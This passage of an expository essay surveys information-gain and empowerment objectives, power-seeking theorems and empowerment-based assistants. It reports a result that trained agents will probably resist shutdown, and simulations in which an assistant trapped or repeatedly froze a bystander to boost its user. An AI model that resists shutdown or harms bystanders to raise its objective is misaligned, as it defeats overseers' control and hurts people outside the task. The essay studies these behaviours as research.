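For example, suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not, and equally likely to have blood type 1 or 2. Kit 1 detects the disease perfectly in type 1 patients and gives random results in type 2. Kit 2 does the reverse. If the blood type is unknown, either kit is right three times in four, which gives 0.19 bits about the disease. A one-step learner starts with a kit and has a total of 0.5 bits after its second test, whether it uses the other kit or checks the blood type. A two-step learner checks the blood type first, which tells it nothing about the disease, then picks the right kit and gets the full 1 bit. Batch design also gets only 0.5 bits, because it has to choose the kit before the blood type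 is known.

The second kit is an option in the ordinary sense, and its value to a learner depends on the order of events. Suppose the agent will get one disease test, and either learns the blood type beforehand or doesn't.

| Kits the agent keeps | Blood type unknown | Blood type known before the test |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.19 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Both | 0.19 bits | 1 bit |

If no news is coming, the second kit is worth nothing. If news is coming, it is worth half a bit.

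It is less clear how often real problems look like this. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026), the first action has an expected gain of zero in all four test environments. An exhaustive search over sequences of actions succeeded in all four, but a greedy rule succeeded in only two. One failure was a slot-machine problem where the agent must pull two particular arms in order and learns nothing from either pull alone. In a maze, the greedy rule's success depended on the order in which the program happened to list the actions.

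Those environments are built to be hard for greedy rules, and Twenty Questions is a milder case. Kriz and colleagues had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, propose four questions at various points in a game about animals and then simulate the questions that would follow. In the first few turns, the question with the best immediate gain was also the best over a longer horizon only about 20 to 40% of the time, which is hardly better than picking at random. Later in the game, this rose to 60 to 70%. Some of the disagreement between immediate and longer-term gain may be noise, because each estimate rests on only eight simulated continuations.

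Being short-sighted did little harm, though. Choosing the first question for its two-step value left about 26 possible animals after two questions, compared with 28 for the greedy choice. If a player can always find a question that splits the remaining animals in half, greedy questioning is a good strategy, and no early question makes the later ones much better or worse.

### Building the instrument first

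Sometimes the option a learner needs doesn't exist yet. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) studies an agent trying to learn the value of one hidden bit. The agent can always use a weak probe, which costs 1 and gives the right answer with probability (1 + γ)/2. It can also use a precise probe that is always right, but only after completing a chain of d + 1 construction steps, each of which has a cost and provides no information.

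A planner that ranks actions by the information it could obtain from them within d steps, per unit of cost, never starts building the precise probe. No reading from that probe can arrive within d steps of the first construction step, so the planner counts the cost of starting construction but no information from it. The weak probe always offers a little information, so it always ranks higher.

The loss has no upper limit. With γ = 0.02, the weak probe is right 51% of the time, and it takes about 3,300 probes on average to reach 95% confidence. If the chain has two steps that cost 3 each, the precise route costs 7. Making γ smaller widens the gap. A planner that looks d + 2 steps ahead would solve this instance, but any fixed horizon is too short for some chain.

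Hassoon and Dredze then ran simulations in which the agent had to work out how the output of one component deep inside a circuit depends on its inputs. They tested a planner that includes the work of acquiring missing capabilities in its estimate of the remaining work. It built the two tools it needed and gave the correct answer in all 100 simulated worlds. The greedy planner built no tools and never reached the required confidence, even with a budget more than three times what the first planner used on average. Hassoon and Dredze designed these cases to expose the failure, and say the results don't show that real science often contains long chains of this kind.

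A far-sighted learner therefore invests in new capabilities, which from outside can look like gathering power. But Hassoon and Dredze's planner built only the tools it needed to answer its question, no matter how many useless ones they added to the list. An empowerment maximiser that can sense which tools exist would have a reason to build the useless ones too, because each adds an outcome it can bring about and detect.

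### What irreversible choices cost

Economists reached a similar condition by asking when an irreversible choice has a hidden cost. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the idea for decisions such as building on wild land.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a version with two periods. Someone can develop a piece of land now, or wait and decide in the second period. Development is permanent. The benefit in the second period depends on an unknown θ, and the owner learns θ when that period starts. Let B₂(1, θ) be the second-period benefit if the land is developed by then, and B₂(0, θ) the benefit if it isn't. The option value of waiting is

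E[ max( B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ) ) ] − max( E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)] )

The first part is the value the owner expects from choosing after the news, and the second is the value the owner expects from choosing before it. The difference is never negative, because someone who chooses after the news can always ignore it.

Suppose that developing a piece of wild land is irreversible. Developing it now brings 10 in the first period, then either 60 or −40 in the second, with equal probability. Leaving it wild brings 0. Developing now is worth 10 + 10 = 20 on average. An owner who expects no news would value waiting at 10, the average second-period benefit, and so would develop at once. But an owner who will learn the second-period benefit before deciding can develop only in the good case, so waiting is worth 30 and the option value is 20. If the first-period benefit were 25, developing at once would be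 worth 35, and the owner should do so even though it is irreversible and gives up the option value.

The same formula gives the value of the second test kit, with bits in place of money. An agent that chooses its kit after hearing the blood type expects 1 bit, while one that commits beforehand expects 0.5 bits. Fisher explains that the option to postpone a decision has value only because the decision maker expects to learn something by waiting. The OECD says this value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. The workshop with known settings has no uncertainty, so a learner loses nothing when the door closes.

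According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the prospect of learning should make people more cautious about irreversible investments if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. The test kits meet this condition, since news of the blood type is worth 0.31 bits to an agent with one kit and 0.81 bits to an agent with both.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers the choice between menus from which someone will later pick one item. A person with a preference for flexibility thinks a menu at least as good as any part of it, and may prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Kreps adds a condition: if the items in menu B would add nothing to menu A, they also add nothing to any larger menu that contains A. He proves that such a person chooses as if unsure about their own future tastes, with the value of a menu A given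 by

V(A) = Σₛ max u(x, s), over the items x in A

where s runs over the tastes that the person might turn out to have. Replace tastes with possible news, and satisfaction with expected information gain weighted by the probability of the news, and V becomes the value of a menu of experiments to a far-sighted learner. Each kit alone is worth 0.5 bits and the pair is worth 1. A one-step learner values a menu at its single best item, so for it the pair is worth no more than one kit.

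So a far-sighted learner prefers flexibility in Kreps's sense, but only among experiments. It places no value on a menu of known settings of the workshop dial, whether the menu has one setting or all eight.

Uncertainty can also favour the irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher's argument assumes independent learning, where information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Under dependent learning, only development reveals the consequences, which strengthens the case for some development. For example, drilling an exploratory well is the only way to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, whereas biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without building on the land. Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is often the more relevant case for environmental decisions.

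Grinding up the rock is dependent learning, and so is striking the only match to see if it works. How much the learner has to use up depends on how soon using more stops revealing anything new. If grinding a tenth of the rock reveals the same 3 bits as grinding all of it, the learner can grind a small piece and keep the rest. If only grinding the whole rock reveals the bits, the learner has to destroy the rock or go without the information.

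### Do the power theorems cover a learner?

Turner and colleagues proved results about most reward functions on the states of a world the agent already understands. Information gain is a single objective, and it concerns the agent's beliefs rather than the world's states.

A reward that depends only on hidden facts cannot make an agent want knowledge for its own sake. If R(θ) is the reward when the truth is θ, an agent with belief b expects Σ b(θ) R(θ), which is linear in b. The agent's possible beliefs after a reading, weighted by their probability, average to the belief it had before. A reading alone therefore leaves the expected reward unchanged on average, and the agent benefits only if it can act on what it learns. Huan and Marzouk cite a general result that a reward linear in the belief cannot rank experiments by how informative they are.

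The usual remedy is to treat each combination of physical state and belief as a single state. Information gain is then an ordinary reward, and the theorems can apply when there are finitely many such states. But the theorems describe what happens under most relabellings of a reward function, and a relabelled version of information gain usually no longer rewards learning. With the coin that might be two-headed, one relabelling gives the highest reward for complete uncertainty, so an agent with that reward would refuse to look at the coin. Thorstad objects that an agent maximises its own values, not shuffled versions of them. That objection is strongest here, because the designers have chosen the objective.

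In the locked-room example, an agent maximising information gain would choose the observatory, although the workshop gives more reward under nearly all reward functions. If each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the agent in the observatory passes through a great many states, so its average reward is close to 1/2. In the workshop, it settles on the best of eight settings, whose reward is above 1/2 in 255 cases out of 256.

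Tarsney's framework allows utility functions over any kind of outcome, so the agent's final belief can count as the outcome. His weaker result then applies and again gives the easy half. The stronger result, under which almost every agent prefers the more powerful position, doesn't apply as stated. It requires that the agent could move a little probability from any outcome to any other. A learner can't move probability from "ends up certain that the coin is fair" to "ends up certain that it is two-headed", because its possible final beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to its starting belief. The result would probably cover learners too if the requirement were restricted to shifts that preserve this average.

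A more natural extension keeps the objective fixed and varies what the agent doesn't know. "Most reward functions" would become "most priors", and a relabelling would change where the unknown facts are. Nobody seems to have published such a theorem, but Turner and colleagues' swapping argument proves a simple case. Suppose each place hides some number of independent bits, and the agent knows how many are in each place but not their values. If it has time to learn everything along its route, its learnability is the largest total hidden along any one route. Now suppose some swap of places turns every route from position B into a route from position A. The swap then turns any arrangement of the bits that favours B into one that favours A, because the best route from B becomes a route from A with the same total. As with rewards, at least half of the relabelled arrangements therefore favour A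 or leave the two tied.

The result differs from the theorems about reward because a learner moves on once it has nothing left to learn in a place, while an agent with a reward function on states stays in the state it values most. On the fork, the left passage lets the agent visit one of four dead ends, and the right passage lets it visit both connected rooms. No swap of places turns the routes on one side into routes on the other, so which passage is better for learning depends on how the unknown bits are spread over the six places.

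| Where the unknown bits are | Learner goes left | Learner goes right |
|---|---|---|
| All in one place, equally likely to be any of the six | 2 times in 3 | 1 time in 3 |
| A random amount in each place, all amounts up to a maximum equally likely | 1 time in 3 | 2 times in 3 |
| The same amount in each place | Never | Always |

An agent with a random reward for each place goes left, where it must choose one of four rooms, two times in three. A learner goes left that often only if all the unknown bits are in one place. When they are spread out, it prefers the two rooms it can explore in turn. Path-counting measures such as trajectory empowerment also rank those two rooms above the four.

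A version of Thorstad's objection would apply even to a general theorem about priors, because an agent's prior is no more random than its goals. Its designers, its training data and everything it learns later shape what it is unsure about. The broadest prior in this literature belongs to the knowledge-seeking agents that consider every computable environment. That prior leaves something unknown almost everywhere, so these agents are closer to the bottom row of the table, where being able to move on matters more than having many options to choose from.

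## What agents and people do under these objectives

The theorems describe agents that always find the best plan, but agents in experiments have to estimate their options. Some early ones could change their environment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put one agent in a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by the game Minecraft. Each turn the agent could step in one of four directions, take or place a block in any of the six adjacent cells, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It could carry only one block at a time.

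The agent had an exact model of the world and no goal. It looked 15 steps ahead. Twelve actions allow about 15 quadrillion sequences of that length, so for each possible next action the program tried 1,000 at random and counted the different places where they ended. It then chose the action with the highest count. A place reached by one random sequence in a thousand has only a 63% chance of turning up in the sample, so the estimate favours places with many routes to them.

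### Building in order to move

Salge and colleagues compared three kinds of agent in a space three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five layers. Over 1,000 turns, an agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels. A flying agent cleared the blocks from the centre and destroyed them. An agent that couldn't climb usually stayed where it was, because it couldn't have got out of a hole. Its score still counted the places it could reach by digging down, so staying put kept those options open.

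In another world, a stream of lava, which was fatal to touch, separated the agent from most of the ground. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and walked across. It compared only the states one step away, so it never planned the bridge as a whole. Picking up the block and placing it on the stream each increased the number of places the agent could reach.

When lava spread from one corner, agents built small islands, dug covered caves, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials, although the score had no term for death. This supports the 2005 claim that empowerment can stand in for survival, but only for an agent that already knows what lava does. Salge and colleagues showed representative runs and gave few statistics.

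The agents built bridges and staircases to stay mobile, though the structures can look like resource gathering. The score counted only the agent's own location, so a block was useful only if it helped the agent get somewhere. The flying agent, which gained nothing from blocks, threw them away. Salge and colleagues suggest that a sensor for nearby blocks could produce different structures. An agent with that sensor might keep movable blocks nearby, for the same reason that the pushable box raised empowerment on Klyubin and colleagues' grid.

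### Two pendulums and a flock

Other agents complicate the measure, because their actions also affect what an agent's sensors register. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat this effect as noise. With one action signal and one reading, their formula reduces to

E = ½ log₂( 1 + S/(N + I) )

where S is the strength of the agent's own effect on its reading, N is the sensor noise, and I is the interference from everyone else. If S is 15 and N is 1, an agent on its own has 2 bits of empowerment. Interference of 4 halves this to 1 bit. An agent can therefore raise its score by increasing its own influence or by reducing the influence that others have on it.

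Each agent's best way of using its actions depends on what the others do. Shah and colleagues therefore update the agents in turn until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing alone. Each agent then takes the action that most increases its empowerment.

One experiment used two pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum and sense only its own angle. An agent has high empowerment when its pendulum is upright, because a small push soon has a large effect. When one agent was much stronger, it usually reached the upright position and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could rise together, but each then generally had less empowerment than in the states where one dominated.

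The strong agent held the weaker one down and benefited from the upright position, which left the weaker agent worse off. It gained nothing from control over the other pendulum, because it couldn't sense that pendulum at all. Even so, this behaviour looks more like seeking power at someone else's expense than any other in these simulations.

Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents, each of which moved at constant speed and tended to turn towards the heading of its neighbours. When the agents weren't maximising empowerment, the flock soon moved in one direction, and average empowerment fell because each agent had less control over its heading. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock instead split into two streams moving in opposite directions. This preserved the agents' freedom to turn, but the simulation contained nothing for them to accumulate.

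The sensor matters here too. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with a 2019 model by Charlesworth and Turner, in which agents maximised the number of different views they could reach. Those agents stayed together and aligned. Both objectives reward open futures, but they produced opposite group behaviour. Shah and colleagues emphasise what each agent observes about its future.

### Rewards for control and for novelty

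The agents in those simulations received the dynamics of their world in advance. An agent that has to learn them might explore to gain control or to learn. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) compared these two motives in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, using small grid worlds where the agent got a reward only for completing a task. They trained a standard reinforcement learning agent and two versions of it with an extra reward.

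The "curious" version earned more reward when a program that compresses and reconstructs sensor readings reconstructed the current one poorly, which usually means the reading is unfamiliar. The empowerment version used two programs to predict the next reading, only one of which was given the agent's action. Its extra reward was the difference between their errors, so it earned more where having the action improved the prediction.

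Massari and colleagues ran each agent ten times on each task and recorded how many steps of experience it needed before its average reward reached the maximum.

| Task | No extra reward | Curious | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms to a goal | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| Find a key, unlock a door, reach a goal | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Fetch a key and use it to reach a ball | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

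The result is clearest on the three-room task, where both extra rewards helped a great deal and curiosity helped more. On the second task, the differences weren't statistically significant until Massari and colleagues removed the third run, in which two of the agents had failed. They counted a failure as ten million steps, so that run alone made up more than a third of the average for each of those two agents.

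On the third task, the empowerment agent was faster than the standard one (p = 0.041). But the researchers chose which agent to test as the faster one after looking at the plots, and a test for a difference in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.08. The evidence that the empowerment agent beat the curious agent is much stronger (p = 0.001). The results from the three tasks suggest that a reward for control can help an agent explore, and that neither reward is always better.

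In Mantiuk and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, an agent rewarded for empowerment never left its starting position. Massari and colleagues also rewarded their agents for completing the task, and their measure only roughly approximated empowerment. Massari and colleagues relate this measure to the mutual information between action and next reading under three assumptions, including that the two prediction programs compress their inputs in the same way.

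The experiment doesn't test whether curiosity leads to power-seeking. Each key opened one door and each episode ended at the goal, so an agent had nothing to stockpile. The curious agent's reward also measured how unfamiliar the current reading was, not how much the agent could still learn over a long horizon. Testing the prediction that a far-sighted learner would gather equipment and resources requires a world where resources last and help with later discoveries.

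### Does training preserve the bias towards power?

The theorems on power are about how many possible goals lead an agent to seek it, but training selects only some goals. *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) accounts for this selection by assuming that the agent has learned one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. Those rewards leave open how much the agent values states it has never visited. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent choosing between shutting down and continuing in a new situation will probably continue.

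Krakovna and Kramár partly answer Thorstad's objection to shuffling an agent's values, because they shuffle only the values that training didn't settle. But their result still depends on an assumption about which of the remaining goals are likely, and a learning method may strongly favour some over others. For example, an agent that has learned to obey instructions could also obey an instruction to shut down, even if nobody tried to shut it down in training.

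### People in a game of combinations

Researchers can't choose a person's objective, but they can compare how well different objectives explain what people do. *Empowerment Contributes to Exploration Behaviour in a Creative Video Game* (Brändle, Stocks et al., 2023) compares empowerment, novelty and uncertainty as explanations for the choices of nearly 30,000 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with four elements and combine them to make new objects, which they can combine in turn. In this game, an object is empowering if it leads to many further objects.

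Players did seem to look for such objects, not only for combinations that would work immediately. This preference disappeared in a version of the game where the objects had no recognisable meanings. Players probably judged an object's potential from what they knew about the real world, where water has more uses than a teacup.

The study is better evidence for empowerment than the experiments with star machines, because players chose freely among many combinations. But the purpose of the game is to collect objects, so players may have preferred objects that lead to many others as a way to build a large collection.

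### Helping one person at another's expense

The assistance methods apply the same measure to somebody else's options, as Cannell proposed. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains an assistant to increase

I(a ; s⁺ | s) = E[ log P(s⁺ | s, a) − log P(s⁺ | s) ]

where a is the person's next action and s⁺ is the state at a random later time. The assistant adds up this quantity over time, discounting later steps. This is the influence that the person actually exerts, not the capacity. The paper reports that the method did better than earlier ones on artificial tests, and that it also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

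It also proves a link to what people want. Let E be the discounted total of this influence and J the person's average reward over many possible goals. For a long enough horizon,

J ≥ (e/β) √E

where e is about 2.72 and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better action. More influence therefore raises a floor under the average reward, though the reward itself can still fall. The proof assumes that rewards spread evenly over all states of the world, and that every state is reachable from the start. The toggle board breaks the first assumption, because the person there cares about the rooms and not about the switches.

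The theorem concerns one person, while *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies settings with two. In its grid worlds, a user and a bystander each follow a planned route to a goal, and an assistant learns to maximise the user's empowerment without knowing either goal. The two people's rewards are independent, and both can stand on the same goal square, so the task gives them no reason to compete.

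They tried four objectives for the assistant, which use different measures of how open the user's future is:

- how much the user's actions reveal about where the user ends up;
- how widely the user's final positions are spread out, which is the measure in *Assistance via Empowerment*;
- how many different positions the user can reach;
- the entropy of the user's final position.

These measures can disagree. A user who is equally likely to end up at square 1 or square 9 of a corridor has a greater spread of positions than one who is equally likely to end up at any of squares 3 to 7, but fewer possible positions and lower entropy. All four measures treat the user as moving at random. Yang and colleagues' mutual information estimate is a lower bound on empowerment in the 2005 sense. They describe it as a lower bound on the influence the user really exerts, but a user who always does the same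 thing exerts none.

In one layout, the user started boxed into a corner and the bystander had to leave through a narrow hallway. The assistant freed the user by pushing a box into the hallway, which trapped the bystander. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. Its objective gave it no reason to pull the box back. Under all four objectives, the bystander had less empowerment and reward than with an assistant that acted at random.

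When the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less but hurt the bystander about as much. The harm also occurred when the assistant had no body and could move any box. In a fourth version, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so more and more often during training.

The assistant probably freezes the bystander because the estimate treats the bystander as a source of random movement, much as Shah and colleagues treat other agents as interference. Suppose the user can stay put or step into the next square, which the bystander blocks half the time. If the user picks an action at random, the action carries 0.31 bits of information about where the user ends up. If the assistant freezes the bystander somewhere else, this rises to 1 bit. The calculation doesn't include the bystander's loss of freedom.

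Yang and colleagues then tested how often the bystander loses empowerment. They varied the positions of the key and goal in the push-and-pull layout, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of 110 versions. In the four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway, which kept the assistant from pushing the box in. They also generated 100 random five-by-five layouts for each of four conditions. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of these layouts, depending on the condition.

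Those percentages don't estimate how often an assistant would do harm in a home or hospital. The program that generated the layouts put the user in a spot with few exits, surrounded it with boxes, and left the bystander a clear route, so the bystander had more to lose than to gain. Both people were simulated, and neither could object or ask the assistant to move a box. The experiment does show that an assistant can harm a bystander even when the two people's goals don't conflict, if it can close a narrow passage.

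One remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the first assistant had caused harm, an assistant with this objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the other 48%. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the assistant is for. Someone who buys a robot for a disabled relative might accept slower help if it keeps the nurse's way clear. The assistant also needs to know what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues expect to be hard when there are many bystanders.

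The sum of the scores also doesn't reflect how options are shared between people, so an assistant that maximises it would trap one person to give another a slightly larger gain. For example, it would give one person 5 bits and another none rather than leave them with 2 bits each.

In Shah and colleagues' pendulum simulation, an agent that maximised the other's empowerment helped it stand upright at strengths where it couldn't have done so alone. In a more extreme case, 99 agents in a flock maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader moved against the flock while the others aligned with one another, giving up their own freedom of direction to give the leader more.

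### Language models that leave decisions to the user

Empowerment is harder to define for someone writing a program, because the possible futures are all the texts the person could write. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) assume that predictable text gives its writer little influence, so they trained a coding assistant to fill in such text and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

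Their method, called Empower, takes programs that people have already written and cuts each one at a random point. A language model then calculates how probable the rest is, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). The assistant learns to write the longest continuation for which

−log₂ π̂(continuation | text so far) < η

where π̂ is the language model's probability and η is a threshold. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and η is 1 bit. The first three tokens together have a probability of 0.65, or 0.6 bits of surprise. The fourth raises this to 2.4 bits, so the assistant learns to stop after three. The method needs no ratings from users.

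In one of two tests of the Empower assistant, Ellis and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 to simulate a programmer working on a set of coding problems, with a small Llama model from Meta as the assistant. On average, the programmer's success rate was nearly three times as high (192% higher) with the Empower assistant as with an assistant trained in the ordinary way to imitate programs.

In a comparison with a strong baseline, 18 people preferred Empower 78% of the time, accepted its suggestions at a 31% higher rate, and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The reported p-value of 0.015 for the preference matches a one-sided test in which 14 of the 18 participants preferred Empower. A two-sided test would give 0.03, which is still reasonable evidence for such a small study. Empower also made 38% fewer suggestions, so even with the higher acceptance rate, people accepted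 about a fifth fewer in total. They may have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less.

The method measures how hard the next words are to guess, not how much influence the programmer has over the finished program. A variable's name can be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, so the assistant stops for a choice that nobody cares about, which is a small version of the toggle board problem. A predictable line can also contain a serious mistake. Users seem to like the result anyway, probably because the surprising parts of ordinary programs are often the decisions.

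### Measuring the influence of language models

Developers might also want to know how much influence a language model has when it acts on its own. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a way to estimate this from records of what an agent read and did, without training the agent to seek influence. The estimate is the average of the quantity I(a ; s⁺ | s) above, with the language model in place of the person.

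Estimating empowerment from text is difficult because the same situation can be described in many ways. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" mean the same thing, but a program that counts different texts would treat them as two states. The EELMA method turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then trains two networks to match present situations to later ones, one of which also takes the action into account. The difference between their scores estimates how much information the action carries about later situations.

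Song and colleagues checked the estimates of an agent's influence in two games where they could also calculate it directly. The games were a five-by-five grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between three rods. The two methods ranked situations in a similar order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. In the grid, an agent shut in by fixed boxes had very little influence, one with an open route had more, and one that could move the boxes had the most.

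Agents with more influence also tended to be more successful. As Song and colleagues added boxes to the grid or disks to the puzzle, the agents' influence fell further below its theoretical maximum, and their average reward fell too. They also report strong correlations between influence and performance in web browsing and tool use. The actions with the highest influence scores often came at turning points in a task, which could help people who monitor AI agents decide which steps to check.

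The score does not measure whether a model seeks influence. Song and colleagues gave the agents randomly chosen goals. A competent agent's actions vary with its goal, so its actions carry information about where it ends up, while a less capable agent gets stuck in the same few states whatever its goal is. The score's correlation with performance therefore depends on the variety of goals. An agent that always pursued one goal in the same way would score zero, even if it took the same harmful step every time, because its next action would be predictable from its situation.
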